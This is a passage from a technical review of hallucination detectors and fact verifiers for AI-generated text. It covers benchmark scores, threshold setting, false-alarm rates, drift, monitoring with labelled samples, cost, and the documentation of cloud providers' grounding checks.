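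The second stage used reinforcement learning. For each claim, the model wrote several answers, each with an explanation and a verdict. An answer earned one point for the correct verdict, one for the correct format, and one if its explanation led an untrained Llama 3.1 8B to the correct label. Training then made answers that scored above the average for that claim more likely.

Si and colleagues tested the resulting model, FaithLens, on the cleaned claims from LLM-AggreFact and Hover. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage, averaged over the twelve datasets.

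| Verifier | Average | Hover |
|---|---:|---:|
| FaithLens 8B | 86.4 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| FaithLens without reinforcement learning | 82.6 | not given |
| MiniCheck 7B | 80.7 | 74.9 |
| ClearCheck 8B | 80.1 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 63.6 |

FaithLens scored 30 points higher than its starting model and 2 points higher than the model that wrote its explanations. Ordinary fine-tuning on the labels alone, with all 52,000 available examples, gave an average of 79.1, so the training method matters as well as the source of the data. Removing the reinforcement learning stage lowered the score by 3.8 points, but that stage also used different examples from the first stage, so the new data may account for part of the gain.

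FaithLens's 0.3-point lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much. GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the twelve datasets and tied on Hover, while FaithLens made up the difference mainly on one set of news summaries and one of meeting summaries. Changing the prompt can also shift a model's score by far more than 0.3 points. o1 averages 76.8 per cent in Si and colleagues' results, but Seo and colleagues' scores for it on the same twelve datasets average 84.5 zero-shot and 90.3 few-shot. The prompt isn't the only difference between the studies, because MiniCheck's average is also lower in Si and colleagues' newer study, at 80.7 compared with 85.1. But o1's average dropped more than MiniCheck's, which suggests that Si and colleagues' set-up did not bring out the best performance of every general model.

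### Overlap between training and test data

A good average over many datasets shows that a verifier generalises only if it was not trained on data from the same sources, and some broadly trained verifiers were. Agarwal trained models of 250 million to 8 billion parameters on eleven human-labelled datasets, seven of which also supplied test sets. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter verifier that writes out its reasoning. Its 24,100 training examples come from LLM-AggreFact's own development split, and its developers kept only those where GPT-4o-mini agreed with the label.

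| Verifier | Training data | Overlap with the tests |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770M | ANLI and synthetic examples based on Wikipedia claims and news articles | No shared dataset, but several tests also use news or Wikipedia |
| ClearCheck, 8B | ANLI and synthetic claims from Wikipedia | Hover also uses Wikipedia, but the developers removed any test claims from the training data |
| FaithLens, 8B | ANLI, synthetic examples of MiniCheck's two types, and multi-step examples | No LLM-AggreFact dataset, but possibly some of the sources behind Hover |
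| Agarwal's models | Eleven human-labelled datasets | Seven datasets, including ANLI, FM2 and WiCE (which is also in LLM-AggreFact) |
| ThinknCheck, 1B | LLM-AggreFact's development split | All of LLM-AggreFact |

The possible overlap between FaithLens's training data and Hover matters because Hover is the only multi-step test in FaithLens's evaluation. Hover's claims derive from HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, and one of the two datasets FaithLens used for reinforcement learning also appears to come from multi-step questions. CoverBench would better test whether FaithLens's reasoning carries over to other material.

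General models may have seen the test data as well, because the LLM-AggreFact labels are public.

### The benchmark in late 2026

MiniCheck no longer leads LLM-AggreFact. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that decision models, a newer kind of system, held the top five places on 15 November 2026. A developer gives a decision model a question and a list of permitted answers, and it returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. Like a zero-shot verifier, it needs no labelled claims from the developer, but it is built only to choose between answers. Some decision models are built on general language models. Cloudflare's Clef, for example, is based on an open 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, according to Le Fil IA's *20 alternatives à Jev* (2026).

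The top five models have balanced accuracies between 78.5 and 79.5 per cent. The highest-ranked, nimble-v4-max, also comes from Bespoke Labs. It averages 78.4 on the benchmark's original ten datasets, compared with 74.7 for the small MiniCheck and 75.3 for GPT-4 in 2024. Progress has been slow, with almost none on some datasets. GPT-4 scored 59.2 on ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, and none of the top five scores above 60.6. On AggreFact-CNN, the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck scored 69.9, higher than any of the top five.

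Poor labels probably explain much of this. On Seo and colleagues' filtered and corrected sample of ExpertQA, MiniCheck had a macro-F1 of 78.8 and zero-shot o1 had 83.8. The measure and the mix of claims differ, but such a large change suggests that the original labels limit the scores. If so, the differences at the top of the ranking show little about which verifier is best.

Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, which they sell, reached 79.51 by combining two decision models with a prompted frontier model that they do not name. The score has a margin of error of about one point either way, so the system is level with the leader. Its largest advantage was on AggreFact-CNN, which has only 57 unsupported claims and where Seo and colleagues found the most doubtful "unsupported" labels.

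Their test of each component alone is more useful for comparing kinds of verifier. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the frontier model had a balanced accuracy of 79.6 per cent, and the two decision models had 78.7 and 77.8 per cent. The errors differed much more. The frontier model flagged 79.5 per cent of unsupported claims and passed 79.7 per cent of supported ones, while the better decision model flagged 67.8 per cent and passed 89.5 per cent. Hobbs and Hinson cite Godbole and Jia for the point that two verifiers can have the same balanced accuracy and make different mistakes.

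Do Rosario and Atef (2026), who work for a company that sells claim verification, found the same pattern with a named frontier model in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*. They tested GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims. Balanced accuracy was 73.8 per cent for Astra and 73.3 per cent for Jev, although Astra cost 187 times as much. With so few claims, the true difference in accuracy could be up to about 5 points in either direction. Jev accepted 23.2 per cent of the unsupported claims as supported and Astra accepted 14.1 per cent, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

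These scores do not mean that GPT-6 Astra is a worse verifier than GPT-4 was in 2024. Jev scores 78.7 on the full benchmark, so the 495 claims may be harder than average. The prompt also told Astra not to write out its reasoning, and at the lower of two effort settings it used no hidden reasoning on 407 of the claims. The higher setting raised its score only to 74.1. The tests by do Rosario and Atef did not include a prompt that encouraged reasoning, or one with labelled examples.

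They also ran the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck on the same claims, but excluded it because it scored so low that they suspected a fault in their own set-up. Other recent studies compare small fine-tuned verifiers with weaker general models. For example, *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) compares a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The newest frontier model named in any of these comparisons is GPT-6 Astra, and the newest one compared with a small fine-tuned verifier is GPT-5.2. None of the comparisons covers the latest models from the leading companies.

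## Using a detector as a safety check

The number of hallucinations that reach readers depends on the detector's threshold and on how common hallucinations are, so an average score alone does not show it. The number can also change after the detector is deployed.

### Missed hallucinations and false alarms

Guan and colleagues do not report how many hallucinations each verifier passed, but the number can be calculated from the verifier's precision and recall. Their main test had 568 sentences from model-written paragraphs, 155 factual and 413 non-factual. The calculation for the Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) model trained on FEVER takes three steps.

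1. Recall was 92.9 per cent, so FiD passed 0.929 × 155 = 144 factual sentences and flagged the other 11.
2. Precision was 35.9 per cent, so those 144 sentences made up 35.9 per cent of everything FiD passed. It therefore passed 144 / 0.359 = 401 sentences.
3. The other 401 − 144 = 257 were hallucinations, 62 per cent of the 413.

The table repeats this for the zero-shot verifiers. The counts come from rounded percentages, so they may be off by a sentence or so.

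| Verifier | Hallucinations passed (of 413) | Factual sentences flagged (of 155) | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FiD, trained on FEVER | 257 (62%) | 11 (7%) | 93% |
| GPT-3.5 | 236 (57%) | 7 (5%) | 96% |
| ChatGPT | 131 (32%) | 15 (10%) | 95% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 35 (8%) | 44 (28%) | 90% |

FLAN-T5 passed 222 fewer hallucinations than FiD but flagged 33 more factual sentences, so it is the better choice on this text unless a false alarm is about seven times as harmful as a missed hallucination. The results were similar for the completed sentences. FiD passed about 33 of the 64 hallucinations and flagged 5 of the 129 factual sentences, while FLAN-T5 passed about 4 and flagged 20.

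Longer answers are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If FLAN-T5's errors were independent, it would flag at least one sentence in 81 per cent of five-sentence answers that are entirely factual. For FiD the figure would be 31 per cent. Errors probably cluster in certain answers, which would lower both figures. But a service that used FLAN-T5 at this threshold and blocked every answer with a flagged sentence would still block many factual answers.

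### What a new threshold can recover

A higher threshold would reduce FiD's misses, and Guan and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Suppose that the scores of factual and non-factual sentences each follow a bell curve after some rescaling. Given that assumption, FiD's AUROC of 85.9 per cent and its error rates at the original threshold determine how one kind of error would trade against the other:

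| Factual sentences flagged (of 155) | Estimated hallucinations passed (of 413) |
|---:|---:|
| 11 (original threshold) | 257 |
| 20 | 170 |
| 31 | 102 |
| 44 | 55 |
| 63 | 21 |

If FiD's threshold were set higher, to give as many false alarms as FLAN-T5, it would let through about 55 hallucinations, compared with FLAN-T5's 35. That would remove most of the difference between them. The estimate is probably a little optimistic, because the same curves imply an area under the precision-recall curve of 79 per cent, and the reported figure is 76.7.

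Changing the threshold does not change the order of the scores. FiD scores a hallucination above a factual sentence in about 14 per cent of pairs, and in those pairs any threshold that flags the hallucination also flags the factual sentence. By the same estimate, FiD would have to flag about 90 of the 155 factual sentences to catch 99 per cent of the hallucinations. Reducing both missed hallucinations and false alarms requires a better verifier or better evidence.

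The new threshold would also suit only text like these paragraphs. For other text, the base-rate correction described earlier can provide a starting threshold, but checking whether that threshold works requires labelled examples of that text.

### How many local examples a threshold needs

If the scores are calibrated, the best threshold depends only on what each error costs. Passing a statement with score p risks a miss with probability 1 − p, and flagging it risks a false alarm with probability p. Passing is therefore cheaper when

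p > cost of a miss / (cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.9. But the scores may be badly calibrated on unfamiliar text, as FiD's were on the paragraphs, so developers have to measure the rates of misses and false alarms on their own examples. OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails*, a worked example for developers, starts with a good evaluation set for this kind of check, then covers the criteria and the prompt.

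The hardest part is showing that misses are rare. Suppose a detector catches all n hallucinations in a random local sample. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest plausible miss rate, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 60 hallucinations and no misses, the miss rate could still be about 5 per cent.

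Here n counts only hallucinations, so the number of statements to label depends on the base rate:

| Hallucinations caught, with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Statements to label if 10% are hallucinations | If 2% are |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% | 300 | 1,500 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 600 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3,000 | 15,000 |

One miss raises the bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and two misses raise it to 6.3/n. Sentences from the same answer often share a subject and a source, so they provide less evidence than the same number of sentences from separate answers.

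The developer can use the same sample to set the threshold. If they place it just above the highest-scoring hallucination in the sample, the bound of 3/n still holds for new statements from the same stream. If they try several verifiers or prompts on that sample and keep the one that looks best, the bound no longer holds, and they need a fresh sample for the final test.

A threshold may also become unsuitable when the detector is retrained. Yan, in *Out-of-Domain Finetuning to Bootstrap Hallucination Detection*, fine-tuned a small language model in three ways to find inconsistent news summaries and tested each version on 100 news articles, with one consistent and one inconsistent summary per article. At a threshold of 0.8, the version trained only on news summaries caught 2 per cent of the inconsistent ones, and the version trained on Wikipedia summaries caught 10 per cent. The version trained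 on Wikipedia summaries and then news summaries caught 50 per cent, and 91 per cent of the summaries it flagged were inconsistent.

The last result also suggests that training on broad data first can make a few local labels more useful. The news training set covered only about 400 articles, and the Wikipedia data seemed almost useless until Yan added the local examples. This was one experiment on a small test set, but it fits the earlier evidence that broad training followed by examples of the target task works better than narrow training alone.

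### Why most alarms can be false

In Guan and colleagues' paragraphs, at least 90 per cent of each verifier's alarms were right, mainly because 73 per cent of the sentences were hallucinations. The share can be far lower when hallucinations are rare. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, which documents a check that compares statements with a customer's documents, gives figures that show the effect. OpenAI tested the check on 300 statements about the finances and operations of Microsoft, Oracle and Ford, half of which the companies' filings contradicted or did not support. When the check used GPT-5 mini as the verifier and was set to catch 90 per cent of the bad statements, 81.3 per cent of its alarms were right.

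Because the test set was balanced, these two figures imply that the check flagged about 20.7 per cent of the acceptable statements (0.90 × 0.187 / 0.813). The next table applies both rates to 1,000 statements at different base rates.

| Hallucinations in 1,000 statements | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 450 | 104 | 81% |
| 100 | 90 | 186 | 33% |
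| 50 | 45 | 197 | 19% |
| 10 | 9 | 205 | 4% |

At a base rate of 5 per cent, a reviewer would find about four false alarms for every real hallucination, and may start to approve alarms without reading them. The check would still reduce the share of hallucinations among passed statements from 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

A developer could accept more misses to get fewer false alarms, but this doesn't work with every verifier. In OpenAI's test, GPT-4.1's precision was 78.5 per cent at required recalls of 80, 90 and 95 per cent. This suggests that it gave most statements one of a few scores, so no useful threshold lay between them.

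### Drift

Drift is a change over time, in a detector or in the text it checks, that makes the detector's earlier test results out of date. The software may keep running without reporting any errors.

Changing the generator can raise a detector's miss rate. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had models of different sizes solve school mathematics problems and asked GPT-4o-mini to judge the solutions without seeing the correct answers. It accepted 12 per cent of the wrong solutions from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55 per cent of those from a 14-billion-parameter model. Stronger models made subtler mistakes, but they also make fewer, so the total number of accepted errors need not rise. Still, a miss rate measured on an old generator is a poor guide to the rate on its replacement. Mathematics is only an analogy for factual claims, although Guan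 and colleagues saw a similar tendency in FLAN-T5's verdicts on text from larger models.

New documents can cause drift even if the generator and the verifier stay the same. OpenAI repeated its test with document stores of 1 to 105 megabytes. The AUROC of GPT-4.1 mini, the default verifier, fell from 91.4 to 80.2 per cent as the store grew, probably because the search returned more text that was similar to a claim but did not settle it. At a recall of 95 per cent, it would have flagged about 17 per cent of acceptable statements with the smallest store and 37 per cent with the largest. (OpenAI describes this model as the most stable of the four it tested, but its AUROC fell the most. GPT-5 mini's fell from 93.9 to 90.9.)

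A routine settings change can alter a safety check. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a contextual grounding check with two tiers. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the Classic tier lowers the score for anything absent from the source, including reasonable inferences, while the Standard tier allows for reasoning and conversational phrasing. The same answer can therefore score differently on each tier, and AWS advises customers to retest their thresholds on their own data when they switch. If an update to the settings omits the tier, the check returns to Classic, so someone editing another setting could accidentally make the check much stricter.

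### Monitoring with labelled samples

The number of alarms is a poor guide to drift. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 statements a week, of which 1,000 are hallucinations. If it misses 10 per cent of the hallucinations and flags 10 per cent of the factual statements, it raises 1,800 alarms a week. If a new generator pushes the miss rate up to 30 per cent, the alarms fall to 1,600, and the generator would seem to have improved to anyone watching that number.

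Rajput and colleagues measured a severe case of this problem. They repeatedly fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on corrections of the solutions that GPT-4o-mini had rejected. In every round, about 3 per cent of the answers that reached users were wrong according to GPT-4o-mini. The true error rate was never below 14 per cent and rose as high as 32 per cent, so it was always more than four times the estimate. They ran this experiment only once, so the error rates in each round could differ in a repeat.

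Monitoring therefore needs labels that do not come from the detector. In the example above, the operator could have people check a random 200 of the passed statements each week. On average, about 2.4 of them would be hallucinations before the change and 7.1 after it. If the operator investigates whenever the sample contains six or more, the probability of an investigation in any given week would be about 4 per cent before the change and 72 per cent after it.

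The sample has to include statements that the detector passed, because these include any hallucinations it missed. A smaller sample of flagged statements gives the share of flags that are false alarms. Annotators should label both groups without seeing the detector's verdict, which might influence them. Operators can also run a fixed set of labelled statements through the detector after every software update. This reveals changes in the verifier or its settings, but not changes in the stream of statements being checked.

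### When a model checks its own answers

Using the generator as its own verifier avoids running a second model, but it can work badly. In Guan and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's ranking of its own statements was near random. Without evidence, its accuracy was 72.1 per cent, lower than the 76.0 per cent it would have reached by accepting every statement. Its accuracy and AUROC together imply that it caught only about 5 of the 56 hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 14 of the 177 factual statements.

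With retrieved passages, ChatGPT caught about 20 of the 56, but its false alarms rose to about 30. FLAN-T5 without any evidence ranked the same statements better (an AUROC of 67.6 per cent) than ChatGPT did with evidence, partly because ChatGPT's all-or-nothing verdicts lower its AUROC.

Rajput and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms that could make self-judging unreliable. The judge may favor text from its own model family, as other researchers have found, and it may share failure modes with the model that wrote the answer, such as the gaps in knowledge described earlier. Changing the wording or style of an answer might reduce the first problem but would not affect the second. A verifier from another developer may have different gaps, although models trained on much the same web text will still share many of them.

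The result comes from one early model and one small dataset, and current models may judge their own answers better. An operator can check this by measuring a model's miss rate on a labelled sample of its own answers.

### Cost and delay

The cost advantage of small verifiers depends on which prompted model they replace, and the prices of such models are falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. For example, a score of 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

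If the cost of verification followed the same trend, the $107 that GPT-4 cost on LLM-AggreFact in 2024 would fall to 63 cents after two years and 5 cents after three, less than MiniCheck's 24 cents. But none of the five benchmarks tests verification, and Roodman and Bye found that after two years, the cost of any given level of performance falls less than fivefold a year. MiniCheck's cost also falls as hardware gets cheaper.

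Other measures show much smaller price falls. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the posted price of the same model fell by only about 10 per cent a year, while the quality-adjusted price roughly halved. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the yearly fall that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and performance level.

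The gap between these figures means that an operator gets most of the savings by switching to newer, cheaper models, and each switch requires a new threshold and a new test. Choosing the strongest model each time does not bring these savings, as the high cost of GPT-6 Astra in do Rosario and Atef's test shows.

Delay may matter more than price in a live conversation. OpenAI timed its check with four models from 2025, including the search of the documents:

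| Verifier | AUROC | Median delay | 95% of checks finish within |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87.6% | 7 s | 43 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.0% | 7 s | 33 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 93.4% | 23 s | 59 s |
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 34 s | 526 s |

The most accurate verifier took more than three times as long as the GPT-4.1 models, and the slowest had the lowest AUROC. A user might wait 7 seconds for an important answer, but 5 per cent of GPT-5's checks took almost nine minutes or longer. Such delays are acceptable only when nobody is waiting, such as when checking a report overnight. Small verifiers avoid most of this delay because they give a single score and can run next to the generator, but they still need a search for evidence.

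### Privacy, versions and explanations

A hosted check requires the operator to send the answer and its evidence to another company. OpenAI's check also requires customers to store their reference documents with OpenAI, and AWS's Standard tier may route requests to data centres in other regions. Hospitals and law firms may not be allowed to store documents with a vendor or send data to other regions. A small verifier can run on the operator's own hardware, but so can an open general model such as FLAN-T5, so the privacy benefit comes more from open weights than from fine-tuning.

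Open weights also make it easier to keep a detector's behaviour stable. The operator decides when to change the model and can keep the old version until the new one has passed its tests. The provider of a hosted model may retire a version, forcing the operator to set a new threshold at short notice.

Prompted models have an advantage when a reviewer needs to know why a statement was flagged. A classifier like FiD outputs only a label and a score, but a prompted model can explain which detail is doubtful and which passage contradicts it. These explanations can also help the reviewer catch wrong verdicts. When ChatGPT accepted the false claim about Georges Bizet's age, its explanation gave the correct age of 36 but counted that as his early forties, which is an easy mistake to spot. However, OpenAI found that turning explanations off cut the median delay by 40 per cent on average without reducing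 accuracy, and it recommends using them mainly for development and debugging.

### Two-stage checks

An operator can combine the low cost of a small verifier with the accuracy of a large model by using the large model only for uncertain cases. The small verifier scores every statement, passes those with high scores, flags those with low scores and sends the rest to the large model. An invented example with 1,000 statements, 100 of them hallucinations, shows how this works.

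| Small verifier's score | Factual | Hallucinations | Next step |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| High | 680 | 10 | pass |
| Middle | 210 | 40 | send to the large model |
| Low | 10 | 50 | flag |

Suppose the large model catches 32 of the 40 hallucinations it receives and wrongly flags 30 of the 210 factual statements. The whole check misses 10 + 8 = 18 hallucinations and raises 10 + 30 = 40 false alarms. The small verifier alone would miss 50 hallucinations if it passed the middle group, or raise 220 false alarms if it flagged that group. At the 2024 prices of MiniCheck and GPT-4, the two-stage check would cost about $2.08, compared with $8.23 for sending everything to GPT-4.

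The check's weak point is that the ten hallucinations the small verifier passed with high scores never reach the large model. This group can grow on unfamiliar text. If a new generator's errors were fluent enough that 30 of the 40 uncertain hallucinations scored high instead, the check would miss at least 40 hallucinations. It would also cost less despite missing more, because it would send fewer statements to the large model.

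The second stage can also fail because it shares the first stage's errors. If both verifiers read the same misleading passage, the large model might accept 32 of the 40 uncertain hallucinations instead of 8. The check would then miss 42 in total, only slightly fewer than the 50 the small verifier would miss if it passed the whole middle group. In Guan and colleagues' study, both FLAN-T5 and ChatGPT made this kind of error on the claim about the first Allied nation to reach Berlin. A second stage is more likely to catch such errors if it runs its own search or uses a different kind of signal, as Su and colleagues' hybrids do.

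The first stage also has to choose the right cases to send on. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that passed questions to an 8-billion-parameter one. It compared the accuracy gained per unit of extra cost with the same measure when the large model answered everything. On medical questions, when the large model also assessed the small one's answers, the advantage was around zero, so sending questions to the large model at random would give about the same gain per unit of cost.

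A stricter second stage catches more errors but may leave little of the saving from using a small model. On hard mathematics problems, Rajput and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini accepted 42 per cent of a small model's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5 per cent. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46 per cent of all answers, and an expensive model then had to replace each one. The small model was wrong on 39 per cent of the problems, so about 37 of those 46 points were real errors. Most of the cost therefore came from using a model too weak for the task, not from excessive rejection of correct answers, which is the explanation Rajput and colleagues give.

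Training the small verifier on the large model's decisions, so that it needs help less often, may harm its performance. Rajput and colleagues tried the equivalent with models that solved problems, and every version got worse, in some cases until it no longer produced usable answers. Their theory predicts that even if such training worked, the final error rate would stay near q₀β₀, where q₀ is the small model's initial error rate and β₀ is the share of those errors that the verifier accepts, because accepted errors never become training examples. If the initial error rate is 20 per cent and the verifier accepts 40 per cent of the errors, about 8 per cent of answers would remain wrong. Sending a small random share of confidently passed statements to the second stage, or to people, would reveal some of these errors.

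### What providers document about deployed checks

Several cloud companies sell checks that test whether an answer is faithful to supplied documents. Their documentation covers the settings in detail but contains few accuracy figures. OpenAI's results are the most informative, but its staff wrote the 300 test statements rather than taking them from customers' use of the product, and the statements are all about three large companies.

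Product claims are harder to use. Tech Brew's *Amazon's new safeguards aim to cut down on AI fictions* (2024) reports Amazon's claim that its check could remove up to 75 per cent of hallucinations. That figure is a best case, and a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a check that blocked every answer would remove all hallucinations. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* gives a response time of less than half a second as a design goal for its check, but includes no measurements. NVIDIA reports that a first layer of guardrails added about half a second in its tests, but those guardrails enforced safety and topic rules and did not check facts.

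Scores mean different things in different products. AWS blocks answers that score below the threshold, so raising it makes the check stricter. OpenAI's score is the confidence that a statement is a hallucination, so raising the threshold makes the check more lenient. Both companies suggest starting at 0.7, though AWS suggests this only for conversational and reasoning uses of its Standard tier. Google's overall score roughly estimates the share of an answer's claims that the documents support, so a ten-sentence answer with one invented sentence might score about 0.9 and pass. A developer can avoid this by requesting a separate score for each claim.

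Some of the documented behaviour matters a great deal for safety:

- If the verifier in OpenAI's check returns a badly formatted reply, the check records an error but treats the statement as not flagged. An operator who wants to block unchecked statements has to watch for these errors.
- AWS warns that, when an answer appears word by word, users may see all of it before the check marks it as irrelevant to their question.
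- Google's check decides for itself which sentences need evidence and exempts phrases such as "Here is what I found." A factual claim that it exempted by mistake would receive no check at all.
- Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a check that supports only English but accepts text in other languages, where its verdicts may be less reliable.

Microsoft also offers a preview feature that automatically corrects unsupported text. In Microsoft's example, a medical summary calls the patient Kevin, but the name in the source is Jane, so the software changes it. This saves a reviewer's time when the source is right, but if the source is out of date or belongs to another patient, the feature would replace a true statement with a false one without warning the reader.
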